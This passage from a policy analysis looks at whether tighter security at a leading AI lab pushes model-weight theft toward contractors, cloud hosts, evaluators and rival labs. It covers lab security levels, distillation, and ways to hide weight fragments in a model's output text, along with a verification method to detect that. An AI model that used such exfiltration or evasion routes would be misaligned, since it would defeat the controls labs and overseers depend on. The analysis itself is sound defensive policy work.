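Companies also differ in the share of thefts they detect, which can make displacement look like a fall in theft. Suppose labs detect half of the thefts they suffer and contractors detect a tenth. If labs and contractors each suffer ten thefts, the public may learn of five from labs and one from contractors. Suppose labs then improve their security and six of their ten thefts move to contractors. The public would learn of, on average, two thefts from labs and 1.6 from contractors. Known thefts would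 have fallen by 40 per cent, although the total would still be twenty.

The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months without being noticed by the lab that hired the contractors, which suggests that the assumption about contractors is not far-fetched. Even when a lab notices a problem, it may not have to report it. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, covers unauthorised access to weights only when it results in death or injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that even the Hugging Face break-in may not count as a reportable incident under the law.

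Voluntary disclosure also skews the record. Anthropic appears in most of the contractor and evaluator cases here, but it also publishes more about its own failures than its competitors do, so its suppliers may be no worse than anyone else's. The Next Web found that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. The cluster of incidents between April and August 2026 partly reflects when companies looked for them, because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's review.

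A breach at a weak link doesn't prove that anyone was diverted there. Ding worked for Google, the people who obtained the API key worked for Anthropic's vendors, and a member of the forum group worked for a contractor. They used access that they or their friends already had, and would probably have done so regardless of how strong the lab's main defences were. Displacement in the strict sense would require evidence that they had wanted to get in another way, as when Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable and expressly chose models with weaker safeguards.

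Anthropic's security effort in April 2026 could provide a better test than any of these cases. Anthropic could count the attempted thefts it detected against itself and its main contractors in the months before and after, and compare the changes with those at a lab that made no similar effort. Criminologists use this design to study police crackdowns. Here the lab would be the treated area, its contractors the catchment area and the other lab the control. The contractors would need the same detection software throughout, or better monitoring could be mistaken for displaced theft.

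## How security differs between AI companies

If the leading lab improves its security, a thief has a reason to turn to a rival only if the rival is easier to steal from and its model is still worth having. Outsiders can't easily check whether a rival is easier to steal from, because labs keep the details of their security secret. The best recent evidence covers only the two leading labs.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

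On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not state hackers. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report.

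Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This lack of access makes the ratings less certain but not necessarily too low, because an outside reviewer can miss weaknesses as easily as defences.

Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about attacks by states. In its August 2026 risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who exploit previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and said no frontier developer could yet stop them. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions ten of these protections, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's network. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so readers can't tell how well the protections work.

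In the risk report, Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it closes easier ways to exploit its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder. This would be tactical displacement from distillation to theft, the opposite of the shift that better protection for weights might cause.

Since neither leader claims to be able to stop a determined state, a spy service has little reason yet to settle for a weaker lab. That could change if one leader reached SL4 and the others did not. For criminal syndicates, the leaders may already be hard enough to rob that another lab would be a better target, if one with a good model is well below SL3.

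Direct tests of the labs' systems are scarcer than ratings. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). A system at SL3 should withstand ten professionals working for months, so a break-in by three people suggests that some part of OpenAI's network fell short of that level. But a lab can guard its weights well even if an outer system is weak.

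Weaknesses in data centres may keep the labs' security at a similar level for some time. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside study that found the top AI data centres were vulnerable to model theft. According to the study, sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably had the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that owners might be unable to refit dozens of sites to the necessary standard. A lab that rents or has already built such a site can't reach SL4 just by changing its own software and staff rules.

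Both leading companies are trying to improve their security. They were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 2027, reasoning that security depends on the weakest link. It has not said that this would bring it to SL4.

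In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto networks isolated from the internet within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into the physical security those environments would need.

### What other labs promise and how outsiders score them

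The other large American labs published their security aims in 2025. xAI wrote that its security was enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, which is close to the aim of Anthropic's current protections. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI listed types of control, such as access management and several layers of defence, without tying them to a RAND level.

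These security aims are hard to compare because Google DeepMind's depend on what a model can do, xAI's on who is attacking, and Meta's partly on cost. A lab's actual security may also fall short of what it promises or far exceed it.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Securing model weights was only one part of treating risks, so a company could gain or lose many points for reasons unrelated to how easily its weights could be stolen.

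The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in the same month. A panel of experts graded eight companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Z.ai (Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range. The panel graded six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harm from current models, but security was not one of them.

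Both scores therefore mostly measure how much a company has written down and how good it sounds. Anthropic shared the top grade in the index while the biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms were off and nobody at the company knew. The low grades may still be informative, because a company that neglects one kind of risk may well neglect others. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's risk report. But safety and security teams do different work, and a company can take theft seriously for purely commercial reasons.

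Membership of industry bodies is another rough clue. The Frontier Model Forum, through which labs work together on safety and security, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. xAI and the Chinese labs are not on the list, so they may learn of an attack on a member later than the other members do.

Weak protection of weights matters less for the main Chinese labs than their grades suggest, because they release the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. Thieves, including American ones, could still target the labs' unreleased models and algorithmic secrets, but there is hardly any public information about how the labs protect these.

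### How far behind the alternatives are

In June 2026 David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). DeepSeek estimated the gap for its own V4 model at three to six months. At the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated, a lab nine months behind has trained its best model with about an eighth of the leader's effective compute.

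The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also narrow down which trailing labs are worth stealing from. A thief gains nothing from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. If the best free model is seven months behind the leader, a trailing lab's weights are worth stealing only if that lab is less than seven months behind.

Suppose the trailing lab is four months behind the leader. Stealing the leader's weights would put a thief seven months ahead of the best model anyone can download, while stealing the trailing lab's weights would put the thief only three months ahead. If the value of the weights were proportional to that lead, the trailing lab's would be worth less than half as much as the leader's. As in the two-firm example, goods worth that much less attract displaced thieves mainly if they are easy to steal.

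A thief could steal a more capable model from the leading lab than any it has released. thezvi's commentary describes an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and keeps for its own use. On a general measure of capability, Model 2 is only about a month ahead of Mythos 5. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. A state that wants to speed up its own AI research might not find a good alternative to Model 2 at another lab. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese labs may also have better models than those they have released.

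The lag also depends on the task. A model that Zhipu released in June matched the latest American ones at finding security bugs but trailed them at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, found that Chinese models could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and argues that governments should pay more attention to what these models can do than to how far behind they are. A criminal who only wants help finding bugs may therefore not need to steal a model from any lab. In that case, better security at the leading lab would not push that criminal to steal from another company, but it would not prevent much of the harm they cause either.

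### Standards that depend on rivals

Some labs have made their strongest security measures depend on what their rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

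The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the first group, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For the second, it promises to run research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and to monitor its own work more closely. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

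Its reasoning starts from the fact that total risk depends on every developer. If one lab stopped to add protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab would fall behind and lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence the others. On this view, a promise to act alone could leave the world less safe.

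For weight security, this argument is strongest when rivals have equally good models and are nearly as easy to rob, as in the first version of the two-firm example. It is much weaker for a lab that is months ahead, because a thief who turns to a rival gets a worse model. SL4 also need not stop a lab's work, although it would slow it down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see.

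Anthropic partly allows for this difference in three promises about competitors:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
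- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises could start to matter soon, because Anthropic thinks AI may be able to automate research as early as 2027. But clear or strong evidence about competitors is harder to get on security than on anything else. If even RAND can't see inside Anthropic's systems, Anthropic can hardly know how well its rivals protect their weights. So the promises that would raise Anthropic's standards may seldom apply, and by default it won't commit to SL4 on its own.

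In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that their protections might depend on what other developers did. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others did the same.

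Critics can reply that such clauses lower everyone's standard. Labs that all wait for one another are like the firms in Kunreuther and Heal's model, neither of which gains by investing first. Even OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer gives limited reassurance. If two labs are at SL3 and a third is at SL1, and the first two only have to stay slightly better than the third, both can drop to near SL1 without breaking their rules. Each might also judge that its own change adds little risk, although the two changes together add a lot.

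A lab can also weaken a commitment by rewriting it. thezvi expects labs to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway, because that is the point of committing in advance. Anthropic has already changed its definition of automated research twice since the February rewrite. It describes the first change as mostly a clarification and says the threshold has proved hard to define. In May 2025 it had also narrowed its security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk it was guarding against came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a trick for getting around the safeguards was more likely to cause that than theft, but this argument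 does not cover a state that wants the model for itself.

Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would anyway, it must publish a comparison of its protections with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve it.

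Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes slow down without waiting for others. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is a small part of a six- to nine-month lead over China, but could matter more against a close American rival.

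A rule that covered every lab would reduce the disadvantage of being the first to tighten security. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The labs partly agree. Anthropic writes that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require security from developers and from the companies that host and run their models.

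## How far the evidence carries over to each AI target

Securing only the leading lab works best if thieves can't get what they want anywhere else. Apart from a few distillation campaigns, nobody has recorded how theft moves between AI companies, so any prediction has to rely on studies of car theft, crimes against banks, espionage and hacking. Those studies apply to some AI targets much better than others.

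### What a thief would find elsewhere

A trailing lab's weights are a substitute for the leader's, so a thief considering them is in much the same position as the Mexican car thieves who had to look in another state for a Ford without LoJack. Only a minority of the prevented thefts moved to other states. Those thieves could find the same model of car, whereas a trailing lab's model is worse, so fewer AI thieves should move. But a hacker doesn't have to travel, which makes moving easier. Zhipu did turn to another lab's model after giving up on Claude Fable.

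Free models make robbing a trailing lab even less worthwhile. In the opinion of ai.rud.is, Zhipu's freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's invitation-only Claude Mythos 5. If so, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5 and nothing by stealing a slightly weaker model. Zhipu evidently believed it was behind before it released GLM 5.3, since it went to some trouble to copy the hacking skills of American models.

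A cloud host has the leading lab's own weights. As Habryka put it in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a lab's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". The weights can also be worth more than the public product built on them. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights from a host that serves it to the public would therefore also have Mythos 5, the restricted model.

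Payment cards are the best comparison for model weights, because a thief who wants a particular set of weights can go to whichever holder guards them worst. Hosts such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long experience of guarding other companies' data and may be harder to rob than the lab. But Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity, and a thief would look for the least experienced of these providers.

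Anthropic's best model may also be stored in fewer places than the models it sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but has no plans to release it. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to copy Model 2 to all the data centres that serve customers.

Most evaluators can use a model but have no copy of its weights to steal. A thief who broke into an evaluator's systems could use an unreleased model until the lab noticed, much as an online group used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview. The thief could also use this access for distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and these clearly improve another model at coding, hacking or biology. Ten thousand is about 7 per cent of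 the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed after its July incidents, so a thief might collect enough from a busy evaluator without standing out. People who only want to use a restricted model, rather than steal its weights, may well turn to evaluators.

A state that fails to steal a model's weights can't use a chip design instead, and American export restrictions give China a much stronger reason to steal from chip firms than any lab's security does. Nothing in the court cases against people who stole from chip firms suggests that they chose those firms because an AI lab was too well secured.

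Chip vendors could still become a route to the weights. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, reports in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that many experts see confidential computing as a key part of protecting them. It uses features of the chip to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Shortly after the release of GPT-4.5, Brundage wrote that it did not yet work for full-sized models. If labs and hosts come to rely on it, a thief who steals details of a flaw from the chip vendor could reach weights in many places, just as the theft from RSA weakened login systems at thousands of organisations.

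Former employees can provide algorithmic secrets but not a finished model. A spy service that can't copy the weights has good reason to approach them, and so does a rival with its own chips and engineers. The insider cases show how well this approach works, but they don't show that any thief chose it after failing elsewhere. Careful recruitment takes time, so any displacement of theft to former employees would be slow.

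| Target | What a thief gets | Closest evidence | Likely movement if only the leading lab improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing lab | A substitute, usually a worse model | Partly protected cars; Zhipu's switch | Partial, and small if a free model is nearly as good |
| Cloud host | The same weights | Payment cards; weakest-link models | Most capable thieves, if the host is easier to rob |
| Evaluator | Temporary use of the same model | Contractors' access to Mythos Preview | Some, by people who want access more than a copy |
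| Chip vendor | A different asset | Trade-secret cases | Very little, unless chips come to guard the weights |
| Former employee | Methods for building a model | Insider cases; hiring disputes | Considerable but slow |

### Criminals and rival companies

Criminals are the thieves most like the offenders in the policing and car studies. Few of them would probably move to another target, because stolen weights are hard to sell and a free model or a stolen account is enough for most fraud and hacking. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar distinction in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, arguing that restricting weights raises costs for the lower tiers of attackers but does little against anyone who can pay for a training run or rob another developer.

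Lower-tier attackers are becoming more capable, however. According to CyberScoop, a September 2026 Anthropic report found that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is even partly true, criminals will attack trailing labs more often whatever the leading lab does, so a rise in such attacks would not by itself be evidence of displacement.

A rival company has more use for the weights but also more to lose if caught. Habryka thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of taking a customer's weights from the company's own machines. He thought an attempt much less likely, and compared the scandal it would cause to Volkswagen's over diesel emissions. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners.

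Companies like these probably weren't going to steal weights, so better protection would displace little theft. They are more likely to hire a competitor's staff. Chinese labs have less to fear from American courts, but the public evidence against them so far concerns distillation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that a credible, enforced safety regime could also reduce the threat from rivals. Companies bound by it would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Labs could then plan their security around whoever remained outside it, probably including some states.

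### What street crime reveals about states

The policing studies found that most blocked crime does not move, but that is an average over many offenders, and a committed minority can behave quite differently. Suppose nine in ten offenders are casual and the rest are professionals. If 10 per cent of the casual offenders and 90 per cent of the professionals move when blocked, overall displacement is only 18 per cent. Car immobilisers in the Netherlands seem to have stopped joyriders more reliably than professional thieves, which fits this pattern.

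Some of the reasons street offenders stayed put, such as fear of rival dealers or discouragement after a failed burglary, also don't apply to spy services. Rivals don't confine an intelligence officer to one territory, and a colleague can take over if the officer gets discouraged.

Fear of arrest is weaker too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that American agencies usually work out who was behind a major hack but find it harder to prove in public. The United States has also not said what it would do to a country that stole a model. Hackers who stay at home and work for their own government therefore have less reason to stop than a dealer who has just seen the police arrest his neighbours.

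Even a state can't attack everything at once, though. At RAND's upper limits, a top-priority operation lasting three years uses as much skilled labour as 30 ordinary ones. The state also needs the same people for operations against ministries, armies and telephone networks.

If the leading lab becomes too hard to steal from, the thieves' best remaining target may have nothing to do with AI. A study confined to AI companies would count the theft as prevented even if the thieves had moved on to, say, a foreign ministry, although the model would still be protected.

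AI is easing attackers' staffing limits. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers working faster and against more systems with fewer resources, and Thiergart mentioned somebody using o3, a now outdated OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux. Some work still needs people, such as winning an engineer's trust. But if AI agents take over most of the hacking, a state could attack the lab, its hosts and its rivals at once. There would then be much more theft but less displacement, because the state would already be attacking the other targets.

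### Ten thieves and where they go

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of target matters. Ten separate thieves would each have stolen the leading lab's weights and done 10 units of harm, 100 in total. The lab then improves its security and stops all ten. Five give up, four steal from a trailing lab, and one steals from a cloud host.

The trailing lab's model does 40 per cent as much harm. That is roughly the relative value of a model four months behind the leader when the best free model is seven months behind. The harm that moves is

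4 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 26.

Half the thefts have moved, but only about a quarter of the harm has moved with them, so the overhaul still prevents 74 units of harm. The next table shows the effect of varying one assumption at a time across its full range. When more thieves move, the additional ones come from the five who had given up.

| Assumption | Range | Displaced harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the trailing lab's model, relative to the leader's | 0 to 100 per cent | 10 to 50 |
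| Thieves who move to the trailing lab | 0 to 9 | 10 to 46 |
| Thieves who move to the host | 0 to 6 | 16 to 76 |

The result depends most on how many thieves rob the host. Each thief who robs the host instead of giving up adds 10 units of harm, compared with 4 for one who robs the trailing lab. The overhaul would still be worth having if all ten thieves robbed the trailing lab, doing 40 units of harm, but it would achieve nothing if they all robbed the host.

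Separate thieves are the easy case, because their harm adds up. Now suppose that all ten attempts belong to one state, which needs only one copy and would almost certainly have got it from the lab. After the overhaul it abandons five attempts and aims the other five at a host, where each has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent.

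If all five fail, the state takes the trailing lab's model instead. In this example, securing the lab alone leaves expected harm at 80 per cent of what it would have been without the overhaul (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.4), even though half the attempts have stopped. If the host were also well defended, so that each attempt had only a 2 per cent chance of success, the figure would fall to 46 per cent.

The example leaves out methods worse than the original theft, such as breaking into homes for car keys. A state that couldn't reach the weights over a network might threaten an engineer's family, which would be a serious harm even if the state got nothing.

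### The case that nearly all the harm moves

One reason for pessimism is the number of ways to attack. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that RAND found 40 meaningfully distinct attack methods, with evidence that attackers use them. A state with standing orders to steal model weights can try these methods one after another and needs only one to work.

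Google has stated the collective version of this argument most strongly. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", in which one company's measures lose much of their social value unless others adopt them too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that adopting some of its measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

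Unlike car theft, some AI harms have a threshold. If a model is good enough to guide a small group through making a biological weapon, a better one may add little, and a trailing lab's model that has passed the same point is about as dangerous as the leader's. Google makes its argument about models that reach such "critical capabilities". In the example with ten thieves, if the trailing lab's model did as much harm as the leader's, displaced harm would rise from 26 to 50. If, in addition, no thief gave up, all 100 units of harm would be displaced.

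The argument is much weaker when the thief wants to be ahead. A state that hopes to overtake American AI research gains less from a model four months behind the leader. Even for threshold harms, the leading lab usually reaches the danger point first. Its security then matters until a rival reaches that point too, and stops mattering for that danger once a free model does. The gaps of three to nine months described earlier may not be long, but governments could use the time to prepare.

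Google also has an interest in the argument, because it gives the company a reason to postpone expensive protections. Its framework allows Google to accept security below the recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. A collective-action problem also doesn't justify the "only if", because measures that thieves can partly evade can still prevent some harm, as LoJack did in Mexico.

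### Brundage's case for protecting weights

Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that labs can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He concedes a good deal to this view. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's Natanz uranium plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion, so some attackers have enormous budgets. He thinks no leading company leads its closest competitor by more than a few months, so none could accept a security measure that halved its speed. He also expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

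Weights are different because customers and most researchers need only the model's answers, so a lab could keep the weights in a data centre whose connections carry only approved kinds of data, up to a fixed daily volume. The weights would be too large to send out unnoticed, and several people would have to approve any deliberate transfer. The lab would hire well-funded attackers to test these defences repeatedly.

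Brundage aims to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. A would-be thief would then do better to train a model, which takes money, time and chips that American export controls are meant to keep scarce. He points out that states seeking nuclear weapons have mostly faced the same choice, and that building a bomb is more practical than stealing one. Displacement from theft to honest development would be very benign.

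Brundage's standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. He expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet soon, if they didn't already. If recreating a model costs $3 billion, a $1 billion operation to steal it breaks even at a one-in-three chance of success. RAND's highest security level, SL5, assumes operations of about that size, so even a lab at that level would have to make success quite unlikely. However, stolen weights lose value within months, as better models appear.

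Brundage also compares weights to the private keys that underpin secure websites, which specialists keep in vaults and use under strict supervision. The comparison works for a model with few copies but is less convincing for one that runs in dozens of ordinary data centres, as Habryka believes Claude does.

His argument is therefore most persuasive for models that a lab keeps to itself, such as Model 2. The lab needs few copies of such a model, outsiders can't distil it through a public service, and rivals may have nothing as good, so a thief shut out by the lab would have the fewest alternatives. thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that Anthropic's current protections are not good enough.

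Algorithmic secrets would still leak under Brundage's plan, and a spy service shut out of the data centre would probably try harder to get them. He replies that secrets matter only because they help someone with enough chips make better weights or use weights better. That limits who can benefit, but China has large labs of its own, so the limit is no reassurance to anyone mainly concerned about China.

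### Whether other labs would benefit

Securing one lab could also make others safer. Many labs use the same software, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across large numbers of machines, so when one lab finds and reports a flaw, the fix may protect the rest. Brundage wants companies and governments to pay for research on common problems and publish secure designs that smaller developers can copy. This would raise security across the sector, which he calls its "waterline", and so protect weak targets, whereas one lab's private improvements might send thieves towards them.

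Shared hosts could have a similar effect. Microsoft hosts models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if either lab persuaded it to guard its data centres better, both might gain. The benefit would be smaller if Microsoft tightened security only around the machines of the lab that asked. But a single break-in at a shared host could also expose both labs.

Labs can also share information about attackers. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* reports that Anthropic used observations from industry partners to identify who was distilling Claude, then passed intelligence to other labs and the authorities. Defenders still seem to share less often than attackers do. Gekker and colleagues describe states that share tools and methods while the organisations they attack often work alone.

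A threat to punish any country that steals a model would in principle protect every lab at once. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who rated a national strategy for such deterrence as their top priority for AI security. The Reagan administration's tougher line on terrorism is a discouraging precedent, since it had no noticeable lasting effect. But unlike most terrorist groups, a government that wants a model has trade and diplomatic relations to lose.

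All these benefits are plausible, but there is almost no evidence of their size. Researchers could measure LoJack's effect on unprotected cars only because they could compare theft in many cities over several years, and no lab has published comparable figures. The nearest thing to a test came when Anthropic shared information after the distillation campaigns it described in February. Chinese labs were sending Claude far more requests by July, and no other lab has released figures showing whether Anthropic's warnings helped it.

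## Which sector-wide security baselines would limit displacement

A security baseline is a minimum set of protections that every organisation in a defined group must have. The rules on steering locks and immobilisers were baselines for cars, and they worked best once nearly every car had the required devices. A baseline for AI would likewise have to cover nearly every place where thieves can find a model, its secrets or its outputs.

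### What a baseline has to do

A baseline limits displacement only if it covers every holder of the asset, so a rule that binds the lab but exempts its cloud host protects very little.

The baseline should also get stricter as models become more capable, not as companies become larger, because a start-up with almost no revenue can hold a dangerous model. The capability rating should apply to the weights without the safeguards around them. Otherwise Claude Fable 5 could get a lower rating than Mythos 5, which has the same weights.

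Finally, someone other than the holder must be able to verify the protections. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, security is worth less to a firm whose partner has none, and a lab can't rely on a host's security if it has no way to inspect it. The inspectors need not publish everything they find. Thieves could use a public ranking of holders to find the weakest targets, whereas publishing only that a holder passed would reveal much less.

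### One security level for every copy of the weights

The most direct measure is to attach the security level to the weights. If a model needs SL4, everyone who stores or runs it would have to reach SL4, including the lab, its cloud hosts and any customer with a copy on its premises. A trailing lab would have to meet whatever level its model required.

Most of the cost would fall on data centres, and some may be impossible to refit. Those sites would have to stop running the most capable models, so a lab would have less computing power for its customers until other sites qualified.

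A host is also hard to check because it has to send out huge amounts of data every day as the model's answers. Someone who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A model picks each word, or part of a word, using its own calculations and a random number, so anyone who has the weights and knows the random number can repeat the choice. A separate, trusted server repeats the choices behind the host's answers and flags words that the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

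The match is never perfect, because identical calculations come out slightly differently on different machines, and a thief can hide data in these differences. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could send less than 0.5 per cent as much information as without the check, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, a free model might be nearly as good. The check adds little to the host's costs, partly because a server can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one.

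The method covers only one route for theft, so it would not detect an employee carrying a drive out of the building. The largest model tested was also probably much smaller than the leading labs' best. But the method would let a lab verify part of a host's security without relying on the host's assurances, which a contract alone cannot do.

Even a perfect rule for securing model weights would leave algorithmic secrets and model outputs exposed. It would also let a trailing lab protect its weaker model less strictly. That saves money where a theft would do less harm, but it could fail if the weaker model was already good enough for the thief's purpose.

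### Evaluators, data suppliers and staff

Labs can pass security duties on to their suppliers by contract, as American defence companies do. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments make this compulsory for some of them. Independent evaluators and other outsiders with privileged access to a model would need protection in proportion to the damage a thief could do with that access. An evaluator testing a model without its safeguards would need much stronger protection than one using the public version.

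Meeting a security baseline could be expensive for a small nonprofit evaluator. A cheaper option is to do the evaluation inside the lab. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This leaves the lab with one fewer network to worry about, but it makes the evaluators' staff more valuable for attackers to recruit. Strict security terms could also give a lab an excuse to keep critics away from embarrassing material.

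Data suppliers are harder to control because they have many workers, such as the 50,000 on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A contract can require better vetting, but the supplier may hire through another company that never signed it. Giving each worker access to only one model, and ending that access when the task is done, would probably achieve more than background checks on all 50,000.

The usual measures for the labs' own employees are vetting, limits on what each person can see, and checks when someone leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider limiting what people can see the most important principle for protecting secrets, since people can't sell what they never knew. Checks on leavers may come too late to stop someone like Linwei Ding, who started copying documents long before he resigned.

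Staff vetting is more useful when all the labs adopt it. If only the leading lab vets its staff, a spy service can place people elsewhere, and rejected applicants can join a rival. A common clearance that engineers carried from job to job would close this gap without a shared blacklist. Gekker and colleagues include vetting designed for sensitive AI work among the areas where labs and governments should cooperate.

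According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an ordinary company could probably reach level 3 of their scale for protecting secrets, which includes a programme against insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 could require government-standard vetting, rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some labs would lose people because of these requirements, particularly foreign researchers who could not get a clearance.

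### Customers, chips and incident reports

Identity checks on customers would make distillation harder, but if only one lab introduces them, distillers can go to another. The labs would also need to share signs of abuse, such as payment details and patterns of requests. When Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and went to another American lab, a quick warning might have helped that lab recognise Zhipu.

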